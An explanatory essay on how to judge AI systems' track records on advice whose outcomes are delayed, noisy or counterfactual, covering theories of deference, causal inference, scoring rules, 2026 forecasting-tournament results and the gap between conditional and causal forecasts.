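# Verifying AI track records on practical advice whose outcomes are delayed, noisy or counterfactual

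## What a track record shows and why advice seldom leaves one

A track record is a set of past judgements by one adviser, each compared with some standard of correctness. People use track records to decide whom to trust on questions they cannot answer themselves, and the same method works for AI systems. It suits forecasts well because anyone can compare a forecast of rain with the next day's weather, and a few hundred comparisons show how skilled the forecaster is. Practical advice on a career, a treatment or a policy is harder to check. The ground truth, meaning the fact that would settle whether the advice was right, may take years to emerge, may depend heavily on luck, and often includes what would have happened under a different choice, which nobody sees. It is therefore hard to say when a person has good enough evidence for deference, meaning acting on an AI's judgement in place of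 their own.

Take an accountant with a steady salary at a large firm and an offer from a company of twelve people. She describes both jobs to an AI system, it recommends that she leave, and she does. To mark that answer right or wrong, somebody would have to know:

- how the new job turned out, and over what period (a move that looks like a mistake after one year can look different after ten);
- how the old job would have turned out, including the promotion or the redundancy that never reached her;
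- how she weighs pay against free time and security, and whether her weights before the move or after it should count;
- how much of the result came from chance, such as a large client going bankrupt;
- what she would have done without the AI, since advice to do what she had already settled on changed nothing.

If she waits, she will learn how the new job went but not how the old one would have gone, so she will have only one side of the comparison.

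### The comparison behind deference

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave an influential account of when it is right to follow someone else's judgement. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) quotes its central piece, the normal justification thesis of 1986, in full. Under this thesis, an authority is legitimate for a person if she would probably conform better to the reasons that apply to her by accepting its directives and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. She must have those reasons independently of the authority. For the accountant advised by an AI, they include her rent, her health and her wish to run something of her own.

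Raz was writing about commands, and in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) he describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's, which is much more than taking advice. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that the thesis supplies the wrong kind of reasons for authority. In one of his examples, a client might do better by treating everything a financial expert recommends as binding, but the expert would still have no standing to give the client orders. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of government, but it matters little here because nobody supposes that the accountant owes the AI obedience. She only wants to know whether she would do better by following its advice.

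Raz attached two conditions that do carry over to advice. The first, the independence condition, is that conforming better to reason must matter more on the question at hand than deciding for oneself. Some people would say that choosing a career fails this condition, and no track record, however good, should persuade them to defer to an adviser on it. The second is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets the test, since otherwise they follow a good one only by accident. Placani doubts that they often can. She argues that passing the test gives a person reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but no reason to believe that it is. This hardly matters for advice, because deferring to an adviser only involves acting on the advice. Her point about vagueness is harder to answer. People may be unable to settle whether they have come closer to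 what reason requires, and the accountant's list shows why.

The thesis compares following the adviser with judging for oneself, but on any one occasion a person takes only one of these courses. The word "probably" makes the thesis a claim about many occasions, so a single bad result does not refute it, but the result of the course not taken is still missing each time. When the adviser recommends what the person would have chosen anyway, the two courses are the same, so only occasions when the two disagree are evidence about whether to defer.

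### How a novice can use a record

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice, someone with no opinions of their own to rely on in a field, can reasonably trust one expert over another. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thought track records might be the best of the five, but scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing the right answers, which a novice, by definition, doesn't know.

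Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes check an expert's claim by waiting. He calls a statement esoteric when only experts can tell whether it is true and exoteric when anyone can, and he notes that a statement can change from esoteric to exoteric over time. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that they have a way of knowing that other people lack.

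Goldman extends the idea to repairs and medicine. Somebody names a treatment for a broken air conditioner or a sick body, and the novice watches the system recover "faster than untreated systems do". Goldman puts those words in brackets, but much of the argument depends on them. The novice already knows that a broken air conditioner stays broken if left alone, so seeing it run again is enough to show that the treatment worked. But most people with a cold get better whatever they take, and most careers progress whatever people decide. In such cases the novice also needs to know what happened without the treatment or advice, which isn't necessary for checking an eclipse prediction.

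Goldman acknowledged that track records are scarce. A juror, for example, cannot collect the past results of two rival expert witnesses. People then fall back on the other sources, which are weaker than they look when the expert is an AI system. Goldman warned that quick, smooth argument is a doubtful sign of knowledge even in a human debater, and language models argue smoothly on almost any topic. He also showed that a second expert's agreement adds nothing unless that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may well fail that test. People defer to AI systems anyway. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference on hard problems as reliance on something a person *perceives* as more capable, and a person can perceive this without any track record.

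Even where a track record exists, there is disagreement about how far to defer to it. Lange (2025) sets out the track-record argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*: if an adviser reliably outperforms you, your best route to the truth is to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two makes you less accurate. That holds only if your reasons contain nothing the adviser missed. The accountant may know that her manager is about to retire and never have told the system. Lange rejects wholesale replacement for this and other reasons. He proposes that people defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but hold back when the question falls outside the domain in which the system was validated, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence the system plausibly did not consider. This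 rule seems more sensible, but it assumes that the system has been validated in some domain, and it is not obvious that any system has been validated for advice on whether to leave a job.

### The option nobody took

Statisticians have a notation for the missing half of the accountant's comparison. Y(1) is how she fares if she leaves and Y(0) is how she fares if she stays, both on some agreed scale. These are her potential outcomes. The effect of leaving is Y(1) − Y(0), and the advice to leave was right if that difference is above zero. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". *Problem of causal inference*, a section of a statistics textbook, gives the example of a patient named Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another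 four years. She would have died after one year if she had had the new surgery, but no one treating her will ever learn that.

A small invented example shows how much this damages a record. Four people follow an adviser's recommendation and later rate their working lives out of ten.

| Person | Advice, followed | Rating seen | Unseen rating, case A | Unseen rating, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave | 7 | 5 | 8 |
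| 2 | Stay | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Leave | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | Stay | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The ratings anyone can collect are the same in case A, where the adviser was right all four times, and case B, where it was wrong all four times.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. One is to assume that things stay the same. A person who flicks a light switch feels sure they have seen both outcomes, on and off, because they assume the room would have stayed dark without the flick. They lose that confidence if the light has been flickering by itself all evening. People make the same assumption about jobs when they use last year at their old firm to judge what this year would have been like there, but it is much less safe because jobs change more than lights do.

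The statistical workaround is to estimate the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], instead of each individual's, by comparing the average outcomes of people who leave their jobs and people who stay. Those who leave tend to have better offers than those who stay, so a plain comparison would make leaving look better than it is. The usual remedy is to assign people at random. Even then, the average can hide the differences between people that make advice useful. An average effect of zero could mean that leaving makes no difference to anyone, or that half the people gain a lot and half lose as much. Advice about whether to leave would be worthless in the first case but extremely valuable in the second.

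A better experiment would randomly assign access to the adviser and compare the people who had it with those who judged alone. This is close to Raz's comparison, but applied to a group. It would show how people like the accountant do on average with the adviser, but not whether the adviser helped her in particular.

### Late and muddled feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), gives reasons to doubt that patience alone can solve the problem of delayed outcomes. Kahneman had studied the errors of professional judgement, and Klein its successes among firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly agreed. They concluded that skill develops when an environment contains stable cues to what will happen next and people can learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both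 rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions develops only under specifiable conditions of this kind.

A profession's prestige does not show whether it meets these conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers. The same person can also be expert at some tasks and not at others. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is rare and late, and they can explain it away. They then carry the confidence they earned on short-term work over to long-term work. People carry confidence over in a similar way when they trust an AI's career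 advice because its spreadsheet formulas always run.

Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was right again and again because he did not wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease. Career advice can have a milder form of this effect, since a person told that their job has no future may stop putting effort into it and so make the prediction come true.

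All this concerns human learners, and an AI system may not learn the way a stockbroker does. There is some reason to expect it to do better in noisy fields. Kahneman and Klein discuss a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared clinical judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules did better largely because they applied weak cues with perfect consistency. But Kahneman and Klein also say that building such a rule requires, among other things, a reliable and measurable criterion and a body of similar cases, and career advice has no agreed criterion. So an AI might have skill at career advice that no human adviser could acquire, and people would still lack the feedback to find out. Waiting longer makes this worse in one respect, because a track record applies only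 to the model version that gave the advice, and few versions stay in use for as long as a career takes to unfold.

### How many decisions it takes

Suppose that somebody could mark every piece of advice right or wrong on the spot. Luck would still be a problem, and it is possible to say how large a one. Consider yes-or-no questions on which a coin would be right half the time. How many must an adviser answer before its record separates it from the coin? By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm about a coin no more than 5% of the time (counting surprises in both directions) and should detect a truly skilled adviser 80% of the time. For an adviser who is right with probability p, the number of decisions is approximately

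n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

When p is 0.6, the numerator is about 1.39, the denominator is 0.1, and n is 194 decisions. An adviser who is right 55% of the time needs 783, and one who is right 70% of the time needs 47. Halving the edge over a coin flip roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

Nobody changes jobs 194 times, so no one can test a career adviser on their own life. The accountant needs even more decisions than that, because she wants to know whether the AI is better than she is, and only the decisions where they disagree can show this. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right in 60% of those cases, it takes 194 disagreements to show that it is better. If they disagree on one question in five, it takes 970 decisions to produce that many disagreements.

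The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, but advice given in the same year to people in the same industry isn't. When a recession comes, many recommendations to leave go wrong together. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the results in a batch of 194 multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 193 × 0.05, or 10.65. The batch then provides about as much information as 18 independent decisions.

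A short record is even weaker evidence of skill when there are many advisers to choose from. An adviser who guesses gets 8 or more out of 10 right in 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, or 5.5% of the time. So out of 1,000 guessing advisers, about 55 will look skilled. If 100 other advisers really are right 60% of the time, about 17 of them will also reach 8 out of 10. Someone who picks from the advisers with these high scores is then more than three times as likely to get a guesser as someone with skill. The same arithmetic applies to a company that tries 1,000 versions of an AI adviser on ten cases and advertises the best. Testing on fresh cases would rule out most of the lucky guessers, since only about 3 of the 55 would get 8 or more of the next 10 right.

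Goldman thought lucky guesses were a small worry when judging experts, because many of the questions they face have a huge number of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. Even with only ten options per question and one right answer, someone guessing on ten questions gets 8 or more right fewer than four times in ten million. But luck is a bigger worry when a question has only two answers, such as whether to leave a job, and even a doctor's guess will often look right if most of the patients would have recovered anyway.

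### Good decisions with bad outcomes

So far "right" has meant that things turned out better than they would have otherwise. Advice can also be right in the sense that it made the best use of what anyone could know at the time. If the small company offers the accountant a 70% chance of a better working life and a 30% chance of an equally large step down, leaving is a good decision even if it ends badly. On decisions with those odds, the best possible adviser is right in the first sense 70% of the time. On questions nearer to a toss-up the ceiling might be 60%, in which case the adviser who needed 194 decisions to be distinguished from a coin flip gave the best possible advice every time.

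In *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Helzner (2026) illustrates the distinction with a system that decides whether an insurance claim gets ordinary handling or goes to specialists. A claim that looked routine on all the available evidence may turn into an expensive lawsuit, while one that the system mishandled may settle quietly. Scoring the system against labelled past cases does not solve this problem. Labels based on outcomes mix skill with luck, and people's habit of judging decisions by their results (outcome bias) makes the mixture hard to notice. Labels from expert reviewers are expensive and record one reviewer's opinion, which another might dispute.

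Helzner proposes checking, in addition to accuracy, whether the system combines probabilities and preferences in line with a stated standard. One such standard is expected utility, under which a decision maker multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. An evaluator can test for this without waiting for any outcome. If the evaluator raises the chance that the small company fails from 10% to 40% and changes nothing else in the accountant's description, the case for leaving should weaken. If the evaluator only rewords the odds, the advice should stay the same.

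Tests like these take little effort to run, and an adviser that fails them badly is hard to defend, but passing them is weaker evidence. An AI system that puts the failure rate of small companies at 2% when it is really 40% could combine its numbers perfectly and still mislead everyone who asks. Detecting that error requires comparing the probabilities with what actually happens, as the scoring rules used in forecasting tournaments do.

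## Forecasting tournaments and questions that resolve

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions about future events, set in advance the rules for deciding each answer, and collect a probability from every entrant. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, the question resolves and each entrant gets a score. AI systems have entered such tournaments in large numbers since 2024, so their record on forecasts is unusually long and easy to check. By the summer of 2026, the best systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters.

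### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so the organisers need a rule for marking it. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (q − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The example below scores two invented forecasters on three invented questions.

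| Question | Outcome | A says | A's score | B says | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the pilots strike by June? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will the bill pass by July? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Average | | | 0.163 | | 0.303 |

Both favored the correct outcome on two questions and the wrong one on the third. But B was so confident about the bill that this one error outweighed the gains from the other two questions, and B would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

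The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

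Some sensible-looking scoring rules lack this property. If the organisers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, B would beat A in the table by 0.35 to 0.367, and anyone who believed 70% would do best to say 100%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. They wrote that the index was also strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to plain distance. The Forecasting Research Institute, the group they work with, conceded the error. The error does not affect rankings, because the index ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores do.

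The leftover term p(1 − p) is the part of the score that comes from luck, and it is large for toss-ups and tiny for near-certainties. An excellent forecaster on hard questions can easily score worse than a mediocre one on easy questions, so raw scores are comparable only when everyone has answered the same questions.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, faces this problem because new AI models keep arriving and old questions keep resolving. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes the system. ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series. One asked whether a swimmer would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions, taken from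 prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, including at least one death, by a given date.

Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in, so no answer can be in a model's training data, but this also delays evaluation. New systems wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard, because the organisers found they needed about that much data for a reliable estimate.

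To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, that estimate is the market price's Brier score. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people identified as highly accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments. On resolved market questions, the median forecast's Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the benchmark's adjusted score is −0.0173. An AI system that beat the market by the same margin on harder or easier questions would get the same adjusted score. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers fit a statistical model in which each score depends on the forecaster and the question.

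### The results of 2026

In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A straight-line projection put parity in November 2026, and a later version put it in May 2027. In July 2026, before either date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also matched the median by this measure. Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though one anonymous entry did too.

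"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so a gap that large would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For the xAI and DeepMind entries the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a real human lead more plausible. The Institute interpreted the results as parity, not AI outperformance.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs *FutureEval*, which includes seasonal tournaments where developers' bots compete and a team of paid professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that the team of ten professionals scored an average of 0.26 points per question higher than the team of the top ten bots. These points come from Metaculus's own scoring rule and do not convert into Brier scores. The two-sided p-value was 0.935,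 so the data provide almost no evidence that either team was better.

The results do not show that the teams were equal either. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the results are consistent with anything from a professional lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6. Even if the professionals led by 6.5 points, the bots did far better than in spring 2025, when they trailed by 20.

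The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgement the following August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), when AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup. He has been working with a company that builds such agents, so he has some stake in the claim, but the leaderboard is public.

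A person deciding whether to defer to a model doesn't need it to match superforecasters. Raz's test compares an adviser with the person's own judgement, and few people are superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues report that the median forecast from members of the public ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024 but 22nd a year later, with many models above it. So since at least 2025, most people would probably have done better on questions like these by using a good model's probability instead of their own.

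How good a forecast people get depends on which AI they ask. The bot team in FutureEval combines ten specialised systems, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot in the summer season. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised ones.

### An old baseline, many entries and a visible price

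Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected within days of the July announcement. Its post *Not So Fast* pointed out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. The company's earlier post *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had noted that the AI systems and the humans were answering entirely different questions, with only the difficulty adjustment to connect them.

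The adjustment seems to work reasonably well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 forecasts, cites the Institute's own simulations, in which adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Dominus also tested for bias, because the adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. The average entrant beats the market more easily when the market forecast is uncertain, but correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered only moved their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

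No adjustment can show how well superforecasters would do today, with two more years of practice and AI tools of their own. The Institute acknowledged that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. No results from that round seem to have been published by early December, and Alexander was still citing the July comparison on November 19. Until those results appear, FutureEval is the best answer to the objection, because it uses professionals who are forecasting now, gives them the same questions as the bots and pools their forecasts into a team median. The two projects have different weaknesses and reached nearly the same result, so together they are more convincing than either would be alone.

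When a tournament has many entrants, some may also do well by luck. By August 2026, 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had enough resolved market questions to analyse, and some companies had entered several systems. Dominus tested each forecaster against the market price on the day forecasts were due. After correcting for the 527 tests, it found 442 forecasters significantly worse than the price and none significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) were significantly better, but Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results.

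Dominus argues that it is fair to waive the correction for these two, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it already topped the table, presumably on many of the same questions. FutureEval handles this better. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus chose its ten-bot team by performance on questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared it with the professionals' team on 99 questions that both had answered. Any luck that helped a bot get onto the team should therefore not carry over to the comparison.

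The most awkward objection to using these records to decide when to defer to an AI is that a model can score well by copying market prices. Tournament entrants on ForecastBench can see a recent market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Because markets are accurate, this earned it the best market score of any model at the time. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement left open whether the new leaders were also copying prices.

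Dominus calculated that an entrant who simply copied the price it was shown would get a Brier Index of 70.93. (The price in the prompt is about ten days old by the due date, which slightly reduces accuracy.) Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 4.67 points higher, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher. Copying alone therefore cannot explain Cassi's score, though the system may well start from the price and adjust it.

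A forecast copied from a market price is accurate but not much use as advice, because anyone can look up the price without the AI. Where no market exists, as with whether a particular company of twelve people will survive, there is nothing to copy, and the record is little evidence of how the system would do. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which had no search tools, had a median index of 68.1 with the market price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

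FutureEval gives a better idea of unaided skill. In Metaculus's design for the series, bots have to forecast before the platform reveals its crowd forecast, and the professionals' forecasts stay hidden as well. This removes the easiest source of copying, but a bot with web access could still find a similar question on another site.

### Tests on past events

To avoid waiting for questions to resolve, many developers test their systems on events that have already happened. They give the model a question from last year and tell it to forecast as if the answer were unknown. This test is unreliable if the model has information about the answer, which can leak in several ways. The training data may include material from after the model's official cutoff date, especially since developers continue to train models after the main run. A search limited to old pages may return one that somebody has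 since updated. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a tester in 2026 uses a resolved question about whether something will happen by 2030, the answer is almost certainly yes, because a no usually can't be confirmed until the deadline.

Asking the model to ignore what it knows does not help much. According to a Metaculus review, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know. The review also lists *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) as a source for the rule that any test on past events needs a strict cutoff.

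Even a small amount of leaked information can change the result of a close comparison. Metaculus describes a test of a system called AIA Forecaster on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. The system's Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecaster median's was 0.111, a lead of 0.003 for the system. The developers reported leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. Leaks would account for the whole lead if they turned about 3 in every 100 typical forecasts into perfect ones. The developers also ran a live test on 64 open markets, where leakage was not a concern, but they said the sample was too small to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

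Metaculus concluded in May 2026 that no one claiming that AI systems match superforecasters had yet ruled out both leakage and noise. The live results from that summer are much better evidence because the answers did not exist when the systems made their forecasts.

### When more capable models forecast worse

A live test with hidden prices and fresh human opponents can still miss a serious weakness if all its questions have yes-or-no answers. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found such a weakness. All three work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so they were in effect criticising their own benchmark. They asked models for a range of values instead of a single probability, such as a median and a figure that the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. They then compared each model's accuracy with its score on a general index of AI capability.

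One experiment simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure turned them around. Models received only the rising part, as a list of unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the series grew in a straight line before dropping, the correlation was +0.61. The problem therefore depends on fast growth that breaks off, and a drop alone does not cause it. The more capable models detected the exponential trend and raised their upper estimates to follow it, while their lower estimates stayed about the same. After the turn, those upper estimates were far too high.

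The pattern also appeared in real data on Covid-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues had picked those cases because growth did break, which makes any forecaster who extrapolates trends look bad. Their measles data are more persuasive because they include all 1,339 American state-seasons from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records, regardless of what happened next. The more capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse at forecasting twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

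Forecasters are rarely given only bare numbers, and adding context sometimes helped. When the prompt named the country and start date of a Covid-19 series, the more capable models again did better than the less capable ones. Context made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. While forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave medians roughly seven million times too high. All the models tested scored 155 or less on the capability index, and stronger ones may behave differently.

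An invented example shows how a good average can hide all this. Two models forecast weekly cases of a disease:

- Model A gives a 30% chance of between 200 and 1,000 cases and rules out anything higher.
- Model B gives a 20% chance of between 200 and 1,000 cases and a 10% chance of 100,000 or more.

The outcome is 50 cases. If the tournament question was "Will there be more than 200?", both models gave a probability of 30% and both get a Brier score of 0.09. The continuous ranked probability score, which Merrill and colleagues used, adds up the Brier score at every possible threshold. Between 1,000 and 100,000 cases, model A gets no penalty and model B gets a penalty of 0.1² at each of 99,000 thresholds, or 990 in total. The difference would also matter to a hospital that had prepared for model B's bad case.

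Averaging over many questions hides the problem further. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so a completely wrong answer on one question in a hundred adds at most 0.01 to the average, however badly it harmed the person who relied on it. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on the Brier score (+0.45) but worse on a score that covered the whole range of outcomes (−0.42). ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions when Merrill and colleagues ran their study, though the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges in fall 2026. Until results from those questions are available, a high place on its leaderboard is poor evidence that a model gives good advice about a housing boom or a new epidemic.

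### Which questions the record covers

Most of the scored questions resolve within weeks or months. The spring 2026 season of FutureEval ran from January to April, and its questions resolved by May. ForecastBench includes some longer ones, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, but these don't count toward scores until they resolve, and forecasts decades ahead need other methods. The questions also concern events that outsiders can observe and agree on, such as a vote or the number of cars Tesla delivers, and the forecaster normally has no influence on the outcome.

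The accountant from the earlier example could use part of this record. AI systems have been tested on questions similar to whether interest rates will rise this year, or whether the small company's largest client will go bankrupt. If her own guess on such a question differs from a good system's, she should probably move most of the way towards the system's. She would have less reason to do so on questions about the company itself, which has no market price and little news coverage.

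Her actual decision needs two forecasts, one for leaving and one for staying, and only the forecast for the option she chooses can resolve. An AI system that ranks high on a leaderboard may not be good at conditional forecasts like these. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts in about late 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

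## Forecasting what a decision will cause

If the accountant asks what will happen if she leaves her job, the answer could be a conditional forecast or a causal one. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if another event happens, for whatever reason. A causal forecast gives the probability of an outcome if someone makes a given choice, setting aside the reasons that normally lead to that choice. She needs a causal forecast for each option, because even a good conditional forecast can be terrible advice. Tournaments mostly score unconditional forecasts and occasionally conditional ones.

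### A pause that looks dangerous

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives the example of a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI models. Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster at 62% if a pause became law before the end of 2026 and 8% if it didn't. A disaster meant an event caused primarily by AI that did more than $1 billion in damage.

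Opus 5's 62% is its estimate of how likely a disaster is in the sort of world where a pause passes. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that a hostile president and Congress would reverse course within weeks only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. Most people would instead conclude from the forecast that the pause itself makes a disaster about eight times as likely. FutureSearch considers the 62% well reasoned, but thinks it answers the wrong question.

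X is the pause and Y is the disaster. The conditional forecast is P(Y|X), and the causal forecast is P(Y|do(X)), where "do" means that someone brings X about from outside. The invented table below covers 100,000 possible worlds and roughly reproduces Opus 5's three numbers.

| | Worlds with a pause | Disasters | Worlds without a pause | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 1,400 | 924 (66%) | 2,600 | 2,080 (80%) |
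| No shock | 100 | 5 (5%) | 95,900 | 5,754 (6%) |
| All | 1,500 | 929 (62%) | 98,500 | 7,834 (8%) |

In this table the pause lowers the risk whether or not there is a shock, yet disasters are far more common in the worlds with a pause, because 93% of those worlds had a shock and under 3% of the others did. If s stands for whether there was a shock, the two forecasts are

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, s) × P(s|X)

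P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, s) × P(s)

The only difference is the last term. The conditional forecast uses how common shocks are among worlds with a pause, and the causal forecast uses how common they are overall, which is 4% here. The causal forecasts are therefore 0.04 × 66% + 0.96 × 5% = 7.4% with a pause and 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 6% = 9.0% without one. (This assumes that the shock comes before the decision and that nothing else affects both the pause and the damage.)

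Other tables would fit Opus 5's numbers equally well, including some in which a pause does harm, so nobody can work out the causal forecast from the 62% and the 8% alone.

Correlations in ordinary data can also be mistaken for causal effects. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk a little at most.

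One remedy is to make the second formula's calculation explicit. Alexander reports that forecasting experts suggested having an AI make a separate conditional forecast for every combination of background facts and then combine the forecasts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right facts, since a list that left out the shock would produce the same misleading answer.

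### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

FutureSearch's own remedy is simpler. It gives its AI forecaster an outcome and a set of options, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000, and adds a paragraph of instructions. The forecaster should imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical, and include other people's reactions. FutureSearch calls the results decision forecasts, and says they are causal only when four conditions hold:

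- Somebody specific is deciding. With a committee, a forecaster starts to think about what would make the committee agree.
- The decider supplies the context.
- The decision is soon, so the forecaster need not guess how the world will change before it.
- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise "no" may just mean "yes, next month".

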